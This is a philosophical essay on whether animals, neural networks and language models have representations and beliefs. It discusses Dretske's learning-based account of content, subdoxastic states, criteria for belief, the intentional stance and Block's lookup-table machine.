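Dretske denied that inborn reflexes involve representation in this sense. A second bird might hatch with an aversion to monarchs because ancestors with that aversion left more offspring. If monarchs had lost their bad taste the year before it hatched, it would still avoid them. So what C indicates during this bird's life does not help explain why C causes M. The bird that learned to avoid monarchs would never have formed the link between C and M if the monarchs it ate had tasted good.

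Daniel Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says that one simple answer is that otherwise thermostats and plants would qualify. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Some state inside it must go along with the season and cause the change, but it isn't appealing to say that thought governs the colour of its flowers. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, though he grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument. The comparison of the two birds gives a better reason, but it applies only if we want to explain an individual's wiring. If we ask why birds of the second kind exist, part of the answer is what a state like C indicated in their ancestors.

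### Which condition does the state represent?

A monarch, a certain wing pattern and something foul-tasting were present at each of the bird's unpleasant meals. According to Dretske, C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich take this to mean that C represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, even if the bird has also eaten a few harmless ones.

They think this gives the wrong result for a rat that only sometimes gets food for pressing a lever when a light flashes. C would then represent only the flashes during which pressing brings food, although nothing in the rat can distinguish them from the others. They find it more natural to say the rat has learned about the light. But if C represents whatever sets it off, the bird's state represents both monarchs and viceroys, and it can never be wrong.

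Stich describes a version of the experiment in which many more conditions occur together. The experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and closes switch B. Switch B connects the bar to the food dispenser. Whenever C occurs, the light is on, both switches are closed, the city's power grid is working, and pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow. Stich is sure that C doesn't have the function of indicating the state of the power grid, but he can't decide between several of the other conditions.

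We can shorten his list by asking what would have happened if these conditions had not occurred together during training. The rat would have learned just the same if the bar had worked through some other circuit, so we can remove switch B. It would presumably also have learned if the dispenser had held cheese, so we can replace Rat Chow with food. But the light and the food both remain, since the rat learned because C occurred when the light was on and because food was available when the light was on. The explanation of the link therefore mentions two conditions, when Dretske needs one.

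Nicholas Shea holds that a state represents the condition that made the resulting behaviour successful. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates this with a frog that snaps at little black flying things. Frogs have kept this habit because such things have tended to be flies, or nutritious, so the frog fails when it catches one that isn't. On this view, the rat's state C represents that food is available, and is wrong whenever pressing after a flash brings no food. Lockery and Stich object that we then can't explain why the rat still presses on those occasions, but we can, because C occurs at every flash and causes pressing whether or not it is right.

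By the same test, the pigeons' training gives us little reason to say that the state that made them peck "malignant" represents cancer. Crowded cells triggered that state, and food reinforced the pecking. The pathologists' diagnosis and switch B both determined when food was available, but the birds would have learned the same thing if the experimenters had rewarded the same pecks for some other reason. The state might instead represent crowded cells, or that pecking this button will produce food.

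In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concludes that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks some of its failures point towards a better theory.

### Ramsey's firing pin

William Ramsey raises a more basic doubt in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), where he complains that "representation" has come to mean "little more than 'inner' or 'causally relevant' state". Many theories apply the word to any state that responds reliably to something. According to *Representation Re-construed*, his most compelling objection is that, on such theories, smoke would represent fire, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen, and a gun's firing pin would represent whether the trigger is depressed. Ramsey makes this objection to Dretske's version too.

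Dretske can answer the examples of smoke and rust, since ordinarily neither controls anything because of what it indicates. The firing pin is a harder case. A gunsmith installs it because it moves when the trigger does, yet it only relays that movement to the cartridge. Any relay must respond reliably to do its job, so the fact that C gained control of M because it responded reliably to F doesn't show that C does more than a relay.

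Dretske could reply that the gun didn't learn, but learning can also strengthen a relay. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. In experiments that Lockery and Stich describe, researchers repeatedly paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another siphon neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock. Lockery and Stich argue that this fits Dretske's account well, although his main examples involve reward for a movement. By his standard, the neuron has become a representation, yet it still relays touch as it did before training, only with a stronger effect on the gill.

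*Representation Re-construed* agrees that the consequences are absurd, but questions whether Ramsey fairly describes what cognitive scientists mean when they talk about receptors. Gualtiero Piccinini, discussing the book in *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, was not convinced either, and doubted that many people would be. But we can doubt Ramsey's account of the science and still think Dretske needs a further condition. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, a popular one is that a representation must be able to function without depending on any specific stimulus. If our bird stayed away from a pond today because it saw monarchs there yesterday, some state in it would stand in for butterflies that are out of sight. A firing pin never does this, and neither does the slug's neuron as described here. Dretske's account may still help explain what such a state represents,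 but we have to look at how the rest of the animal uses the state to find out whether it represents anything.

### Is gradient descent learning?

Butlin argues that a network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, meets Dretske's conditions. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, partly because of that correlation.

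The arithmetic supports him. Take a connection from a unit inside a network to the output for "shirt". Let a be the unit's activity, y the network's score for "shirt", and t the right answer, 1 for a shirt and 0 for anything else. With a standard measure of error, each picture changes the weight of the connection by

η(t − y)a.

Suppose that early in training the score is 0.5 for every picture, and that the unit is active (a = 1) for 90 of 100 shirts and 10 of 100 other things, and otherwise silent (a = 0). Over all 200 pictures, the weight changes by η(90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) = 40η. For a unit active for 50 pictures of each kind, the changes cancel out. So the first unit gains control over the answer and the second doesn't, because only the first unit's activity is correlated with shirts.

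According to *The New Associationism* (2026), gradient descent makes small adjustments that reduce an error in prediction. Rescorla and Wagner's well-known 1972 account of animal learning proposed that classical conditioning works in a similar way.

Gradient descent differs from the bird's learning in that it changes all the weights at once. The bird could see monarchs before it learned to avoid them, so learning only had to connect an existing indicator to a movement. A network starts with random weights, and the steps that strengthen a unit's connection to "shirt" also change what the unit responds to. The unit may respond first to pale patches, then to collars, and finally to shirts. We can still explain each small change by what the unit indicated at that moment, but there may be no one condition F that explains the finished connection. A weight may also grow because it corrects the errors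 of other units. If a unit gains influence over "shirt" mainly by cancelling another unit's response to hangers, it isn't obvious what Dretske should say the unit represents.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related difficulty for theories that base content on function. These theories require the rest of the system to use a state in an organised way, but they take that organisation for granted. The rat had legs, hunger and a working brain before it entered the box, whereas in a network that starts with random weights, training has to produce the states at the same time as most of what uses them.

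Butlin reports that Dretske went further in 1993, arguing that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are artificial neural networks. Dretske's claim is also hard to reconcile with AlexNet, whose engineers chose the learning procedure and the labels but did not connect any particular pattern to "panda".

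Butlin concludes instead that Dretske's conditions are too weak for *agency*, because AlexNet meets them but pursues no goal, and its outputs have no effect on its next input. He also argues that a system trained by reward remains an agent after its developers stop it from learning, because its outputs still result from what it learned. The same reasoning applies to representation on Dretske's account, since a state that gets its content from its past doesn't lose that content when the weights stop changing.

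Recent work on large networks gives some support to looking at a state's history and use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations between a network's states and the world can't settle what the states represent. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger. An accidental match between a state and something in the world doesn't count against Dretske's account, provided the match played no part in training. Landau and Keren recommend Shea's theory, on which learning can give states their functions without evolution, and they want researchers to find out how other parts of a network use each state.

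### What a language model's training rewards

Even if gradient descent is the right kind of learning, we still have to ask which condition it rewarded. A language model's first stage of training rewards it for predicting text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continues "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" then gives a false answer, but it still correctly predicts what people write, so by the standard of this training it has made no mistake.

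*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models learn by predicting text rather than by acting in the world, a difference that many theories of meaning treat as decisive. Williams thinks it is less decisive. A model might track which cities are capitals because this helps it predict text, or it might track only which words tend to occur together. The facts and the word patterns can differ, since people may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal states to fit one or the other more closely, to see which adjustment improves its predictions more.

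Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind those people prefer. Williams argues that this stage can reward a model for being right about the world, because raters' preferences often depend on what an answer says and whether it is true. But when a rater can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward. On such questions, truth plays the same role in the model's training as switch B did in the rat's.

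## What a belief needs beyond a representation

In the fourth step of the argument, we infer that an animal or a network has beliefs because a state inside it represents something. People have many representations that hardly anyone would call beliefs, so this step needs its own argument, whether the state got its content through learning, as Dretske thought, or in some other way.

### Depth from random dots

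Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, takes an example from experiments by Béla Julesz. Julesz filled a 100-by-100 grid with black and white dots at random and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. A random pattern contains no perspective or overlap, so the visual system must have been measuring how far the dots' positions differed between the two eyes.

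Let D be a state in this process that represents that a certain dot lies slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot does on the right. D could be wrong, for instance if the visual system matched the wrong dots. It also affects what the person says she sees. So it is a representation in the sense used here, but we wouldn't say she believes anything about the positions of dots on her retinas. If we ask her why the section looks nearer, she can't tell us. Stich calls states like D "subdoxastic", meaning that they help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs.

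Stich finds two differences between D and a belief. People can normally report what they believe, but the person cannot report D. D is also cut off from most of her reasoning. It can lead to beliefs about how near things look, and perhaps to a few others about what she sees. If she *believed* that the dot was displaced, she could combine this with other beliefs and conclude that the apparatus was working, or that she had won a bet. She could also get that belief from a measuring instrument or from someone she trusted. But Stich thinks that probably no belief can lead to D by inference. Even if we show her that both patterns are printed on flat card, the section will still look nearer.

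Reports don't help much with dogs, which can't make them, or with machines trained to produce them. D's isolation from other beliefs is a more useful clue.

Gilbert Harman denied that there is an important difference here. He argued that we infer distance from cues such as overlap and texture, and that these inferences start from retinal stimulation. Since the perceiver uses the stimulation in inference as one uses beliefs, Harman thought there is some reason to say that he believes it. If Harman is right, the fourth step needs no further argument. If Fodor's argument, in which Fred infers that there is a shirt on the chair, establishes representations, it also establishes beliefs.

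Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. The disagreement is about more than words, because D and the belief that the dot is displaced have very different causes and effects. If we called both beliefs, we would soon need a new word for the second.

### Perceiving and acting without believing

D is about the retina, so we might suspect that it falls short of belief only because it isn't about the world outside. Tyler Burge's account of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) suggests otherwise. Burge gives a central place to perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property of something as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. A woman 1.7 metres tall takes up an angle of about 0.17 radians at a distance of 10 metres and about 0.085 radians at 20 metres. Her image on the retina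 halves as she walks away, but she doesn't seem to shrink. For small angles,

height ≈ angle × distance,

so a visual system that also estimates distance gets 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 metres the first time and 0.085 × 20 = 1.7 metres the second. If it takes her to be 10 metres away when she is really 20, it will represent her as 0.85 metres tall, which is a mistake about her and not about the retina.

Burge thinks constancy is enough for perception, and that many animals, including some insects, perceive in this sense. But he doesn't think constancy is enough for belief. The content of a belief is a proposition, such as "the woman is taller than the gate". A creature can see the woman as having a certain height without being able to reason with propositions about her.

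Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, agrees with Burge that only some psychological processes need explanations in terms of content. But he argues that we can explain early perception as computation, without mentioning what its states are about, and that we need content when a process is open to revision by information from anywhere. If he is right, the height calculation may give us less reason to speak of representation than Burge supposes, and openness to revision, one of the usual requirements for belief, also helps determine when content explains anything.

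Some representations also guide action. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open the hand far enough, and its weight to lift with the right force. In *Between Perception and Action*, Nanay calls the states that do this pragmatic representations. They are perceptual and typically unconscious, and when they are incorrect they guide the movement badly, as when someone lifts an empty jug too fast because it looked full.

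Nanay thinks that beliefs and desires explain only a small minority of our actions, such as taking an umbrella when it rains. For most actions, he says, only pragmatic representations mediate between the senses and the muscles, and grasping the umbrella's handle requires one too. Animals and small children can run from danger or chase things, so they must have pragmatic representations, whether or not they have beliefs. Nanay's claim about most human actions is bold, but the argument here needs only the weaker claim that some skilled, goal-directed behaviour can come from representations that aren't beliefs.

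### The same information for different goals

One proposal is that such a state is a belief only if the system can use it in pursuit of many different goals. A dog that believes its owner is at the door may go to greet her or hide under the table, depending on what it wants. If a state always produces the same movement, we can describe it equally well as information or as a command, so the behaviour gives us no reason to call it a belief.

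Dretske's bird learned to turn away from monarch butterflies. If its state C only ever causes that response, C fails this requirement, and so does the metal strip in a thermostat. But suppose the bird later needs milkweed fibre for its nest and flies towards the monarchs, which live around milkweed. The bird would then be using the same information for a second purpose.

This can't be the only requirement, because perception can meet it. An animal uses its perception of depth to jump, strike and avoid falls, even if its other knowledge has little effect on what it sees.

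### Evidence from any quarter

Almost anything might turn out to bear on whether a belief is true. Clarke's *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* gives the example of Bob, who wants a biscuit and is standing next to the tin. We expect him to open it, but not if we learn that it is locked, unless we also learn that there is a large hole in the back. We couldn't have listed in advance everything that might change our minds. Fodor held that reasoning of this kind is open, at least in principle, to any of a person's beliefs. He contrasted it with perceptual systems, which are "encapsulated", meaning that what the person knows has little effect on them. D fails the requirement of openness because information about the flat card never reaches it.

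An encapsulated state may be able to represent something as sophisticated as a person's goal. Clarke discusses a study in which three-month-old infants adjusted their posture when an adult moved to pick them up, perhaps within 100 milliseconds of the start of the approach. Recognising a speech sound, one of the fastest mental processes known, takes 125 to 167 milliseconds on one estimate. If the infants were responding to the adult's goal, they apparently had no time to reason about it. Clarke tentatively concludes that perceptual systems can identify some goals by themselves, though he acknowledges that the infants may have responded only to some simpler feature of the movement. If he is right, a state can represent what somebody is trying to do and still be no more a belief than D is.

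Applied strictly, the requirement would also exclude many human beliefs, since people cling to opinions despite good evidence against them. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that philosophers tend to overestimate how sensitive to evidence the states we express in words are, and to underestimate how sensitive the states we don't express in words are. Still, resisting evidence is different from being unable to respond to it. A smoker who dismisses his doctor's warning usually looks for some reason to dismiss it, such as a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. He is responding to the warning as evidence against his belief, even though the belief hasn't changed. Nothing similar happens in the woman's visual system when she examines the card.

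### What follows from it

A belief should also be able to lead to other beliefs. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further premises, almost any belief can help produce almost any other.

Stich's example of a state that fails this requirement comes from grammar. Fluent speakers can usually tell whether a new sentence is grammatical without being able to say how, and he supposes for the sake of argument that they do it using stored rules. Let *r* be one of these rules. A linguist who believes *r*, and who also believes that if *r* is true then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A speaker who merely has *r* stored in her language system can accept the same conditional without drawing that conclusion, even though she relies on *r* whenever she speaks.

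Being able to report a state doesn't guarantee that it has inferential links to other beliefs. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of someone who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to draw the conclusion. We might say that he believes the principle but reasons badly, or that he has only learned to say the words. To decide, we would look at what else he does with the principle.

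Davidson thought that the links between beliefs are a reason to doubt that animals have any. *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (Couto, 2022) explains that, for Davidson, a creature can't have a belief about a tree unless it has many other beliefs, such as that trees have leaves and grow from roots. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and then barks up at a tree. Davidson held that a belief must have a definite content, and that we have no way of choosing between descriptions such as "the dog believes that the cat went up the tree" and "the dog believes that the cat went up the maple".

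Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that it is debatable whether all of *our* beliefs have definite contents. She adds that even if both beliefs and sentences do, it doesn't follow that only a creature with sentences can have beliefs. Davidson allowed that there is no fixed list of beliefs one must have about trees. The dog may know nothing about roots and still expect the cat to come down, watch the lower branches and give up when it sees the cat on a wall. These are links too, though far fewer than a botanist has, and "tree" may be a poor word for what they are about.

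### Putting the parts together in new ways

Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a requirement on how thoughts are built. If someone can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, she must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is angry must also be able to think that Ann is angry, even if Ann never is.

An alarm panel fails this requirement. It has one lamp for a fire in the kitchen and another for a flood in the cellar, but no combination of these lamps means a flood in the kitchen, because each lamp stands for a whole situation and has no part that stands for the kitchen. With 10 rooms and 10 kinds of trouble, such a panel needs 100 lamps, while a system that combines names of rooms with names of troubles needs only 20 names. The difference also affects reasoning. We can conclude from "the kitchen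 is flooded" and "the fuse box is in the kitchen" that the fuse box is in danger, because the same idea of the kitchen occurs in both premises.

It isn't clear how much recombination belief requires. A monkey might infer from A's dominance over B, and B's over C, that A will dominate C, but be unable to reason in the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. Such a monkey can recombine its representations of individuals within one topic but can't carry the pattern over to another. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that we can often make sense of what animals do and correctly credit them with reasons, even when those reasons are tied to particular contexts. She therefore separates having reasons from being able to make general inferences with concepts. If she is right, the monkey may have beliefs about rank that are poorer than ours in this respect, and the generality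 constraint is an ideal that believers can approach to different degrees.

### Knowing that one can be wrong

The most demanding requirement comes from Davidson's paper "Rational Animals" (1982). A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised. Davidson held that surprise requires him to be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what is so, and therefore to have the concept of a belief. He thought the same held for belief in general. Roskies reconstructs the argument as follows:

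1. Whatever has any propositional attitudes (beliefs, hopes, fears and so on) has beliefs.
2. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whatever has the concept of belief has language.
4. So whatever has propositional attitudes has language.

In his teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy uses the male wasp as an example of a creature that fails the second condition. The hammer orchid's lip resembles a female wasp, and male wasps that try to mate with it spread the orchid's pollen. Murphy thinks the wasp has no mistaken belief, because it just does what it does. A person who took a plant for another person could realise that he had been wrong.

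Davidson brings in language because he thinks a creature on its own might make mistakes but could never get the idea of a mistake. Murphy imagines two monkeys that give one signal for lions and another for gazelles. In poor light, one monkey gives the gazelle signal for a lion, and the other, which sees the lion clearly, notices that the signal doesn't fit. Davidson calls this arrangement of two creatures and a shared object triangulation. Roskies answers that nothing in it requires speech. She also points out that the second monkey must already take the first to be part of an outside world, so triangulation can't be the source of that idea.

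Her main reply is that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both the second and the third premise true. Suppose that having the concept means understanding that someone else has a false belief, which psychologists test for in children. Most of them think that children can do this at about four. But children of two or three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs without the concept, and the second premise is false. Other psychologists claim to find this understanding in infants who can't yet talk, and if they are right, the third premise is false.

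Suppose instead that the concept requires only a sense that things may not be as one takes them to be, and that surprise shows one has this sense. Infants then seem to have the concept before they have language. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two.

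The infants' longer looking is stronger evidence against Davidson's conclusion than it is for infants having a concept of belief. A simple device could predict what will be behind the screen, compare this with what appears, and keep its camera running longer when the two differ. It could do this without any idea that it had been wrong. So if longer looking is enough for surprise, surprise doesn't require the concept of belief, and if it isn't enough, we don't yet know that infants are surprised in Davidson's sense. Neither possibility is a reason to think that belief requires language. The definition of belief used so far requires the ability to change one's mind in response to evidence, but not the ability to think about one's mind.

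Couto reads Davidson more charitably, as claiming only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On this reading, Davidson's arguments are about our evidence, and the dog may still have beliefs.

### What the word "belief" names

For Fodor, the thing that must meet these requirements is a particular state inside the system, one that helps to produce its behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory of this kind. Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, held that to say someone believes something is to say that she is disposed to act, react, think and feel as if it were true in a great many situations. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, illustrates Ryle's view with a niece who believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. The niece confesses when she has done something wrong, feels safe with her mother and expects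 forgiveness. On Ryle's view, citing the belief makes sense of her confession by placing it in this pattern, and requires no assumptions about the processes in her head.

Ryle could agree that she wouldn't have confessed without the belief, but he denied that the belief was part of an inner mechanism that produced the confession. Most philosophers came to disagree with him after Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it is connected with the action's cause. Curry replies that nobody has shown that people ordinarily think of beliefs as inner causes, and that the psychologists who assume this mostly cite Davidson.

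Eric Schwitzgebel has developed the most discussed recent version of Ryle's view. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he holds that facts about actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience settle what someone believes. He claims this handles mixed cases well. In Tamar Gendler's example, a visitor steps onto a glass walkway over a canyon, says sincerely that it is safe, and trembles. On Schwitzgebel's view, she has part of the pattern that goes with believing it is safe, and there may be no further fact about whether she believes it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes to Ryle's account don't succeed. A defender of inner states could say that the visitor believes the walkway is safe but trembles because of a state that, like D, her beliefs can't correct.

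The word "belief" may name two things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, separates attitudes of belief, which people attribute to one another in everyday life, from cognitive states of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. In one example, a barista, a customer and her three-year-old son all believe there is hot coffee in a mug. The barista represents a French roast at 196°F in locally made stoneware, while the boy calls every drinking vessel a mug and has only a rough idea of "hot". They share an attitude of belief, but their internal states differ in content and effects. A bat and an owl can both believe there is a mouse in the grass, though the bat finds it by echoes and the owl by sight.

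Curry also argues that the same inner organisation can go with different attitudes. Ella feels no joy and says that she wants to die. Brown takes people at their word and says she believes that she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, so he says that Ella is confused about what she believes. Both know all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well. Curry compares them to people who see the same photograph of a dress as white and gold or as blue and black, and concludes that what Ella believes is relative to the person interpreting her. This example is less persuasive than the café example, because we could also say that Jones has a bad theory of belief that happens not to make his predictions worse.

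The two readings can give different results for the same system. Curry believes that he can help himself to a certain brand of coffee from a certain lounge on weekday mornings. He lives in a way that fits this belief, so on the dispositional reading he has it. But he may have only separate representations of the coffee, the lounge, the days of the week and what is free of charge, and no single internal state that a scientist could identify as the belief.

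A more extreme case, adapted from Ned Block, is a machine that runs an office by looking up every possible situation in an immense table and doing what is listed there. If the entries are good enough, the machine will appear to use the fact that a room is free in pursuing many goals, to revise its plans when the receptionist says the room is taken, and to draw the right conclusions. Anyone who identifies belief with a pattern of behaviour must say that the machine believes the room is free. Those who identify belief with an inner state will disagree, because each situation has its own entry and no state carries the information from one to another. Schwitzgebel could avoid attributing the belief by asking about the machine's experience. The same disagreement arises over Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, and over language models.

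The table below therefore lists two kinds of evidence for each requirement. Behavioural evidence could be enough by itself on the dispositional reading, but on the inner-state reading it is a reason to look for the other kind.

| Requirement | Fails it | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use with many different goals | A thermostat's metal strip | When its goal changes, the system puts the same information to a new use | One state affects what the system does under each goal |
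| Revision by evidence from any quarter | State D, in the random-dot experiment | Kinds of counter-evidence it has never met before change what it does | Different kinds of evidence all alter the same state |
| Inferential links to other beliefs | A speaker's stored rules of grammar | After learning "if p then q", a system that already takes p to be true acts on q | Altering the state for p changes the conclusions that depend on p |
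| Recombination of concepts | An alarm panel with one lamp per situation | It copes with new pairings of familiar things and familiar properties | The same parts recur in the states for different pairings |
| A grasp that one can be mistaken (disputed) | The wasp on the orchid | It checks first when a mistake is likely, and afterwards treats its earlier response as wrong | A state represents an earlier state as false, beyond merely signalling a mismatch |

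## What ignorance of the inner workings justifies

For a dog, or a language model whose billions of weights nobody can interpret, we usually have plenty of evidence about its behaviour and very little about its inner workings. Some people who explain such a system's behaviour by its beliefs justify this by our ignorance of those workings. Others think the ignorance is irrelevant to whether the explanation is justified. The two arguments sound alike because both start from the lack of a mechanistic explanation.

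### Not known, or not there

The office assistant described earlier is a language model that books meeting rooms. Anna says that nobody knows how its weights produce an email to the receptionist, so for now we may as well say it thinks the receptionist can find a room. Tom says that no single mechanism covers the forms, the emails and the swaps, so we miss what they have in common unless we mention the goal of getting a room.

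Anna's reason is about the limits of our knowledge, so it gets weaker as researchers learn more. It would also apply to a thunderstorm, whose course nobody can trace in full. Tom's reason is a claim about the assistant itself, and he may be wrong, since there may be a single mechanism that nobody has found.

Tom would also be arguing from ignorance if he ruled out such a mechanism only because he couldn't imagine one. Descartes seems to have made a similar mistake. He argued that we could tell a mechanical copy of a man from a real one, because its organs would need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could have enough arrangements to handle everything that reason can. Bennett agrees that a physical system would need a great many mechanisms to do this, but sees no reason why a brain shouldn't contain them. He suspects that Descartes didn't know how small the brain's working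 parts are, and may have assumed that no two mechanisms could share parts.

### A program with a complete listing

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, at first seems to side with Anna. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

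He then considers a program whose complete listing we have. We could predict its behaviour by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs, but he still sees several reasons to ascribe them. We may be unable to observe the program's current state, or the simulation may run a billion times too slowly. The listing may be harder to understand than a set of beliefs and goals. We may find a fault sooner by asking what the program wrongly believes. And we may want general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.

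McCarthy says all these reasons come from limits on what we can find out and use. But the last reason is closer to Tom's argument than to Anna's, because a faster computer would only give us a longer list of results.

McCarthy's own heating system shows how belief talk can help even with simple devices. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and couldn't because a valve was stuck. Bennett, who denies that thermostats have beliefs, could accept this as a handy way to list the possible faults. McCarthy goes further and calls the ascription legitimate. He points out that the beliefs we ascribe to thermostats vary less than their mechanisms for measuring temperature.

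McCarthy sets conditions on the beliefs we ascribe to a machine. They should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly with new observations, and make the machine's behaviour reasonably rational. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we ascribe none to a stone. McCarthy compares the task to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that its behaviour is like a very short message, and McCarthy offers two sets of beliefs for it without being sure which is better.

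### When a pattern is real

If talk of beliefs helps us predict behaviour, it must capture some regularity in that behaviour. When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we look for this regularity by working out what a thing ought to believe and want, and we predict that it will act accordingly. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a regularity real.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Random errors then reverse some of the dots. Listing every dot always works and takes 900 bits, but we can often save space by saying "bars, with these exceptions". Dennett holds that a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

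Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits. If 9 dots are wrong, we need about 10 bits to identify each, so the whole description takes about 50 + 90 = 140 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, and the total of 780 is only a little less than the 900 needed without mentioning the bars. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, so mentioning the bars saves nothing.

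Two people can describe the same data differently, and both may be right. Given dots that form a noisy pattern of bars, one person may predict the next dot from the bars alone and accept frequent errors, while the other uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of the dots that don't fit the bars. Dennett says that if both do better than chance, both patterns are real. Similarly, we can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at him without tracing the light to his eyes and the signals to his muscles.

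In Dennett's next example, the mechanism is fully known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two on stays as it is, and any other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every cell perfectly. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognises it as a chess player can predict what it will do by asking which move is best, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

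McCarthy imagined robots living in the Game of Life. They know its rule and its starting position, but they simulate it more slowly than it runs, so their simulations never catch up with the present. No other method could predict every arrangement in advance either, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. If he is right, the robots would need intentional explanation even with complete knowledge of the physics.

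As Dennett describes their disagreement, Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if we could find the pattern in behaviour again, with less noise, in structures inside the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly result even if none of them has that order, especially when selection favours the result. This is close to Bennett's picture of one goal and many mechanisms.

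But Dennett's test is much easier to meet than Bennett's. "The switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70" and "it wants the room at 68" both describe a thermostat's behaviour more briefly than a list of everything it has ever done, so both pick out a real pattern by Dennett's test. To show that we need the intentional description, we have to compare it with the best mechanistic description as well as with the full list.

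### Would a discovery cancel the beliefs?

According to Bennett, Davidson took him to imply that intentional explanation of a thing's behaviour could stop being justified because we had discovered a single mechanism behind that behaviour. Bennett replied that only the existence of such a mechanism matters, not our knowledge of it.

Davidson's worry is a good objection to Anna. If only our ignorance entitled us to say that a chameleon wants a fly, the chameleon would stop wanting flies on the day a physiologist published the mechanism, although nothing in the animal had changed. On Bennett's view, the publication would show that we had been wrong about the chameleon all along. If the physiologist instead found a thousand mechanisms in a dog, each leading to food in its own way, we would have better evidence for what we had said about the dog's beliefs and no need to correct it.

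This means that we can be mistaken for a long time without knowing it, as we can about anything whose inside we haven't examined.

### A machine that looks everything up

The most serious objection to inferring beliefs from behaviour comes from a hypothetical machine that behaves perfectly but works by a mechanism nobody would call thinking. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) starts with all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a finite set because English has a finite number of words. Programmers keep every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They base these replies on a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

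The machine stores all these strings. When someone types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour. The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever anyone types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

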